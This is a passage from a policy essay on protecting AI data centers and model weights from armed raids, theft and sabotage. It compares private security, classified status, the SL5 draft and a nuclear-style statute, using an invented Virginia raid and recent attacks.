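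Any regime for AI would need a technical standard to enforce, and the federal government has begun to write one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, examines threats to the computers, storage and networks in an AI data center. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems and the staff to a related initiative, so a developer would learn almost nothing from it about securing the entrance to a site. Private companies may use the guidance voluntarily.

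### The case for military-grade rules

Others share the view of the political scientist Arnold, whose plan for classified AI appeared at the start, that commercial security is too weak for the most capable models. The economic argument is that a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals its weights. It loses some business, while the public might suffer cyberattacks or worse. A developer that pays for excellent security also risks falling behind a rival that does not. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who said security was lax because of the wish to move fast. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this competitive pressure.

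Another reason to act early is that a shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip designers must include security features before they finish the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers who wait until the danger is obvious will be unable to add these protections in time.

The objection to these rules is that they would be expensive and slow everyone down. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict standards could shut out smaller companies and help foreign competitors, including Chinese developers that may not face similar rules. Some of the delay would come from the SL5 draft's ban on interactive programming inside the weight enclaves, which means all code that touches the weights needs testing and approval first. The draft's limits on data transfer might also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Its protected network contains no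 publicly accessible systems, so a developer could use an SL5 model for its own research but could not run a public chatbot from that network.

The restrictions on foreign staff may do even more harm. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting export control on weights would make it very hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on. In the short term, it might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

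Both sides have a good case, but the objection applies much more to some measures than to others. Code reviews, isolated networks and limits on foreign staff affect researchers every day, whereas armed guards at the perimeter hardly slow them down. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so twenty posts would take 100 guards. If each guard cost $150,000 a year, they would cost $15 million a year in total, compared with the billions of dollars it costs to build a large AI data center. A developer that rejected the rest of the military model as too slow could still afford the guards.

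## What each arrangement would change in an armed attack on an AI site

The value of a guard force depends partly on who might attack. RAND describes two ways of stealing weights by armed force. In an armed break-in, a hostile organization sends trained people who may drug the guards or use violence, and may or may not try to keep the raid secret. In a military takeover, soldiers or an exceptionally large criminal group seize the building.

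RAND considers an armed break-in much more expensive than sneaking in, and riskier for the sponsor. The sponsor does not want its people arrested, so a confrontation can escalate quickly, and highly trained attackers are easier to trace. RAND gives the example of a Chicago data center where attackers overpowered the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. The thieves probably wanted the machines rather than the data on them.

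RAND thinks a state could take over an AI site without much difficulty, because armies train to attack much harder targets. But the state would lose a great deal and probably face serious retaliation. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND also mentions the military attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine as a sign of what could happen to AI models that become strategically important. Neither case is a good guide to a raid in Virginia, because Myanmar's army was seizing power at home and the attackers in Ukraine were already fighting a war.

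The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about hacking and the danger from insiders, but their answers about physical attacks varied widely. Specialists therefore have no agreed estimate of how likely an armed raid is.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent attacks involved fire, bullets and drones, and none of them seems to have been an attempt to steal weights.

- In November 2025, anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, France, according to Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*.
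- In early 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Lubrano reports that the anarchist network behind it named AI data centers among its reasons.
- In March, drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East and caused temporary outages. Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).
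- In April, an Indianapolis councilmember who had backed a data center found 13 bullet holes in his home and a note that read "No Data Centers", Fortune (2026) reported.
- In November, someone phoned in a shooting threat to a data center in Georgia. Managers partly evacuated the campus while police investigated, according to WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026).

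The most direct attack on a frontier developer took place in San Francisco on April 10. A 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the chief executive's home and then went to the company's headquarters, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Lubrano identifies the executive as Sam Altman and the company as OpenAI. The man allegedly struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Security staff approached him while he was holding kerosene, and city police arrived to find him with incendiary devices. In July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

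Lubrano describes the attacks as fragmented and carried out mainly by lone individuals and small cells. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit, credible threats remain a small part of what data center opponents post. But more organized attacks are possible. According to SOFX's summary of a Wired report, an intelligence center in northern Virginia warned that antigovernment extremists had done preliminary planning for attacks on data centers.

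### Who guards AI sites now

Owners of American data centers mostly decide for themselves how to guard them. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government found no sign that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements specific to data centers. Some owners hire contractors such as Salute, which supplies guards and equipment from the start of construction, and some sites have robot dogs.

The large cloud companies publicly describe fences, cameras and guards on duty around the clock. They generally do not publish how many of those guards carry guns, what kind of guns, or what orders they have if someone starts shooting. They have good reason to withhold these details, which would help an attacker, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how well a developer's weights are protected against a raid. The armed escort that reportedly took OpenAI's weights to Los Alamos is a rare public example of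 armed protection, but it guarded a delivery rather than a site.

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends overlapping layers of protection and spending in proportion to risk, but its twelve principles set no standard for guards, weapons or response times. Dunton (2025), writing for the same association, reports that many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and that the biggest companies sometimes spend less than 1 percent.

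Those percentages can still be a lot of money. PitchBook (2026) puts average construction costs at about $10.7 million per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt site costs about $1.07 billion, not counting chips. Five percent of that is about $54 million, and 1 percent is about $11 million. But this is a one-time budget for fences, doors and cameras, while guards have to be paid every year.

### One raid under four arrangements

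Consider an invented data center in northern Virginia. A landlord owns it, and a frontier developer leases several halls and keeps its best model's weights in one of them. At three in the morning, five people with rifles force their way through the gate and set off an alarm. They plan to reach the hall, take some storage drives, wreck the servers and leave. If nobody interferes, they will start the damage 8 minutes after the alarm and drive away after 12. The first two police officers can be there in 9 minutes, and a tactical team in 50. (All these numbers are made up.)

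**Ordinary private security.** The landlord's guards call the police, lock what they can and warn the staff to hide. Some guards may have pistols, but five attackers with rifles outgun them, and the guards may well have orders to stay out of the way. The two police officers arrive a minute after the damage begins and three minutes before the thieves leave. They may delay the escape or follow the car, but they are unlikely to enter the building and defeat the attackers.

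**A cleared site with classified weights.** In this scenario, the developer and the government have overcome the legal obstacles, and the weights are Top Secret and kept in an open storage area. If the site has security-in-depth, responders may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, so they can comply with the rule and still arrive after the thieves have left. Without security-in-depth, they have 5 minutes, which is soon enough to see the attackers on their way in. But their only firm duty is to find out what is happening, and they may be the same pistol-carrying guards as before.

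**A company that follows the SL5 draft** keeps the weights in an enclave with heavier construction and interlocking doors. Suppose these delay the attackers by 6 minutes, so that the damage begins after 14 minutes. The company's responders should arrive within 5 minutes, if the draft's limit for unlocked material applies to running servers. The draft does not specify whether they are armed. Even if they only watch and report, the police now arrive 5 minutes before the damage begins instead of a minute after. In this example the added delay helps more than the faster response. Encryption may also make stolen drives useless, but it does not protect the servers from physical damage.

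**A site under a statute like the nuclear one.** Suppose Congress requires the developer to defend the site against a defined group of attackers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires of plants that hold bomb material, and lets the developer seek permission for weapons that state law forbids. When the alarm sounds, a trained force with rifles is already on the site. It has practiced against mock attackers and can start fighting within a couple of minutes. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one in which the law requires a force that can win, though the force could still lose, especially if the real attackers are stronger than the defined group.

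| Arrangement | Who must respond | How soon | Weapons | Whose law on force | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private security | Whoever the lease and the guard contract specify | No general federal limit | What state law and the guards' licenses allow | The state's | Landlord, usually through the rent |
| Cleared site, classified weights | Guards, police or, with approval, cleared employees | 5 or 15 minutes for Top Secret open storage, 30 for Secret | None required; state limits apply | The state's | Developer, with some recovery through government contracts |
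| SL5 draft | The company's chosen responders | 5 minutes, or 15 if the material is locked up | Not specified; state limits apply | The state's | Developer |
| Statute like the nuclear one | An armed force that the developer must maintain | Fast enough to defeat the defined attackers | Enough for that task, including some the state forbids if the regulator agrees | Mostly the state's | Developer, probably including the regulator's fees |

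Virginia's law on force would restrict the defenders little during the gunfight, because the attackers would be threatening people's lives. It would restrict them more at the end, because under all four arrangements a private guard generally may not shoot a thief who has dropped the rifle and is running away with a drive. To allow that, Congress would have to go beyond the law for private nuclear plants and borrow from the Energy Department's rules on deadly force.

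Arriving sooner helps little if the responders usually lose, because the chance of stopping an attack is the chance of arriving in time multiplied by the chance of then winning. Suppose ordinary guards and police have a 40 percent chance of arriving in time and a 10 percent chance of winning, which gives 4 percent overall. If classification doubled the chance of arriving in time to 80 percent but left the chance of winning unchanged, the overall chance would be 8 percent. A nuclear-style force with a 90 percent chance of arriving in time and a 70 percent chance of winning would have a 63 percent chance overall. The real figures could be very different.

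### What classification would add

Classification would improve security in several ways, some of which would help against an armed raid:

- Vetting. Employees with access to the weights would need federal background investigations. A raiding party does much better with an accomplice who can describe the building or open a door, so vetting may be the most useful item on this list even against armed attackers.
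- Inspection. Government reviewers would check the containers, alarms and records, though not often.
- Alarm standards. The developer would have to meet the NISP rule's requirements for alarms, inspections and response times.
- Reporting. The developer would have to investigate and report suspected losses, and report signs of espionage or sabotage.
- Counterintelligence help. The government would have a regular channel for warning the developer about foreign spies and for hearing about suspicious approaches to its staff.
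- Criminal penalties. Some people who passed the weights to others would face longer sentences.

The government could provide some of this threat information in unclassified form. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* asks intelligence agencies to identify foreign efforts against AI developers and share what they learn through classified and unclassified channels. Bloomberg Government reports that the FBI has already increased its contact with data center operators. A warning that a group is watching a particular site could do more to prevent a raid than a faster alarm response.

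### Which espionage laws would apply

The main espionage statutes, sections 793 and 794 of the federal criminal code, protect information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. Classification would help prosecutors show that the weights meet this description and that the government tried to keep them secret. Two narrower statutes apply only to classified information, but neither fits privately trained weights well.

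| Section of 18 U.S.C. | What it punishes | Role of classification | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 | Taking, leaking or, through gross negligence, losing defense information | Evidence, but not a formal requirement | 10 years |
| 794 | Giving defense information to a foreign government | Evidence, but not a formal requirement | Life, with death possible in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Required, but most weights concern other subjects | 10 years |
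| 1924 | Removal of classified material by government employees or contractors | Required, and the government must have originated, owned or possessed the information | 5 years |
| 1831 | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | None | 15 years |
| 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit | None | 10 years |

The maximum sentence would rise most for someone who gives weights to a foreign government, from 15 years to life. An employee who takes them to a rival company already faces up to 10 years under section 1832, and section 793 has the same maximum. Section 793 might make it easier to convict someone who publishes the weights on principle, because prosecutors would not have to prove intent to benefit anyone economically.

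Section 793 also applies to people entrusted with defense information, who can go to prison if their gross negligence lets someone steal it or if they know of a theft and fail to report it promptly. Trade secret law has no such penalties for a developer's security staff. Ordinary mistakes do not amount to gross negligence, but the possibility of prosecution would give managers a personal reason to take the rules seriously.

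These statutes would make little practical difference for the five armed attackers. The man accused of the San Francisco attack faces 5 to 20 years on the explosives charge alone, and the government did not need to show that anything in the building was secret.

### What classification would leave alone

Some of the things that decide how an armed raid ends would be the same the day after classification as the day before:

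- The developer would have no defined group of attackers to defeat.
- The guards' weapons and powers would still depend on state law, and nobody would have to arm them.
- The local police would have the same officers, the same distance to travel and the same other emergencies to handle.
- The power supply, the cooling equipment and the developer's unclassified halls would get no new physical protection under the NISP rule.

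Power and cooling systems are especially important targets for sabotage. Damage to a substation or a cooling system could shut down a whole site, so an attacker who wants only to stop a training run might never enter the data center or come near a classified hall. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that attackers may turn to easier targets as companies protect their executives and campuses better.

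### Whether a whole campus could be an open storage area

The construction standard makes it practically impossible to bring the generators and the substation under the rules by treating the whole campus as one open storage area. The standard describes an enclosed space with permanent walls, a floor, a ceiling and solid doors, and a fence around parking lots and fuel tanks does not meet that description. Security Magazine compares large data center campuses to self-contained cities, with cooling systems, fuel storage and utility connections spread over a wide area.

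The standard does not set a maximum size, so a single hall could qualify, and perhaps a whole building. But a data center has large openings for air, pipes and cables, and the builder would have to block or harden any that a person could get through. Everyone who entered without an escort would also need a clearance and a reason to see the weights, which would be awkward for electricians, cleaners and cooling engineers. A developer would usually do better to draw the boundary tightly around the machines that hold the weights.

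The rest of the campus could then count toward security-in-depth, so a developer that built a better fence could be allowed a slower response to the hall.

Developers could also put their most sensitive weights in a separate building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models at Security Level 5, with equipment that lets data travel in only one direction. Guards could protect one small building much more easily than a campus. But limited connections and fixed software make such a site poorly suited to most commercial services, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

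### When the landlord and the developer differ

At the invented site, the developer owns the weights and the landlord employs the guards. If the weights were classified and the developer held the facility clearance, the developer would have the duty to protect them. The landlord would not become a cleared contractor just by owning the building, but it could still control the gate, the cameras, the alarm wiring and the keys.

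The lease would have to give the developer whatever it needed to perform its duty, which might include exclusive control of its halls, the right to install its own alarms and a say in who enters the corridors outside. The landlord's guards would need clearances if they could open the halls and were responsible for doing so. If the landlord were a rival AI company, the developer would probably want those guards to be unable to open the halls.

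State law can complicate the choice of guards. In Virginia, if the landlord hires a licensed firm to guard the whole building, the firm's armed guards would seem to have the state's extra arrest power in the developer's hall. The developer's own employees apparently would not. Using its own employees might therefore give the developer closer control but guards with less legal authority than the landlord's. The developer could also hire a licensed firm itself.

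Someone also has to be in charge during an attack. If the landlord's guards want to evacuate the building while the developer's guards want to lock it down, they could get in each other's way. Bloomberg Government quotes an industry expert who says that sharing a building complicates the relationship when things go wrong. This potential conflict is a good reason to follow the Security Industry Association's recommendation to involve security specialists before signing a lease.

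Congress would face the same problem if it wrote a statute on the nuclear model. A nuclear plant's license names the company responsible for security. A law about AI could give that duty to the developer, which knows what the weights are worth, or to the landlord, which controls the ground that an armed force has to defend. It would probably work best to give the duty to the developer and prohibit the developer from keeping covered weights in any building where it lacks the necessary control. The developer could not then blame the landlord for a weak gate, and landlords who wanted its business would have to offer terms that gave it that control.

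### Theft, sabotage and stolen hardware

Many security experts would object that this attention to armed attacks is misplaced, because a thief who wants weights will use a network or an employee. There is good evidence for this. The two armed methods are a small part of RAND's list. Mission Critical cites five reported incidents of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centers between 2006 and 2016, compared with dozens of significant data breaches from cyberattacks in the first half of 2023. The physical count is old and surely misses some incidents, but the difference is very large.

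Two recent cases at AI companies also point to insiders, and armed guards would not have helped in either. Federal prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The trial will begin on January 20 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). xAI has sued a former researcher who, it alleges, admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

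An armed raid would also alert the developer at once that it had lost the drives, and investigators would start looking for whoever sent the attackers. A foreign intelligence service that could get the weights quietly would therefore have little reason to choose a raid. Better network security and vetting could make a raid the least bad option, but for now the objection is convincing for theft of the weights.

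The objection is weaker for sabotage and the theft of hardware. RAND's list covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights, so it wasn't meant to measure the danger to the building. An attacker can destroy equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars without learning anything about the model. AI servers are also valuable to thieves who don't want the weights, as ordinary servers were in Chicago.

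War increases the danger of an armed attack. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. In *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025), Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman from northern Virginia, says Russia went after Ukraine's data centers when it failed to hack the country's telecom networks. If he is right, better defenses against hacking can push an attacker toward physical force. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) after the strikes on Amazon's sites expects attacks on data centers to become more common, including outside the Middle East.

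But armed guards would not have stopped many of these attacks either. Guards at a data center cannot protect a power cable across town or a councilmember's house, and rifles are a poor defense against military drones. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little about a bomb from an F-16. Against most sabotage, a developer benefits more from spare capacity, a second power supply and copies of the weights at another site than from armed guards. Lubrano likewise recommends redundancy, so that one attack cannot bring down a whole system.

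A developer that keeps copies of its model weights at three sites would still have them if saboteurs burned one site, but it has to guard all three against theft. Armed guards are most useful against attackers who come to the site in person, and the case for giving the guards special authority depends on how well armed and organized those attackers might be.

### Whether licensed guards and the police are enough

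Licensed armed guards and the local police are probably enough for the kind of attack AI companies in the United States have faced so far. In San Francisco, the company's security staff confronted one man with kerosene and the police arrested him, and neither needed machine guns or federal arrest powers. A developer can already hire such guards, and in many states it can also pay off-duty police officers, who keep their police powers while they work.

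Another advantage of this option is that it leaves most of the dangerous work to people who have public training and answer to the public. A private force with rifles creates its own risks. For example, a guard could shoot a protester or a lost delivery driver. Because credible threats are still rare, a developer that armed dozens of guards with military weapons might cause more harm than it prevented.

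However, the police may not be ready for a larger attack. Many new data centers are in rural counties where a sheriff has only a few deputies on duty at night. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need a role in planning and need the industry's help to train and prepare. A developer could pay for joint exercises, give the police floor plans and agree in advance on who takes command. These steps are cheap compared with a standing force and need no new law.

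Five trained attackers with rifles could still overwhelm two guards and the first patrol car. To stop them, the developer needs either barriers that hold until a tactical team arrives or an on-site force that can fight. In the invented raid, the tactical team takes 50 minutes to arrive, and few commercial buildings could delay well-equipped attackers for that long. A larger team of licensed guards with good rifles might win where the state allows such weapons. In a state that bans them, the developer would need something like the nuclear plants' preemption authority.

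The claim that guards and police are enough therefore holds for lone attackers and small groups with simple weapons, but it is doubtful for a trained team. No private force, even one with special authority, would be enough against a foreign army. Public evidence does not establish how likely a trained team is to attack an American AI site. That likelihood would matter more to the choice between licensed guards and a nuclear-style force than whether the weights at the site were classified.
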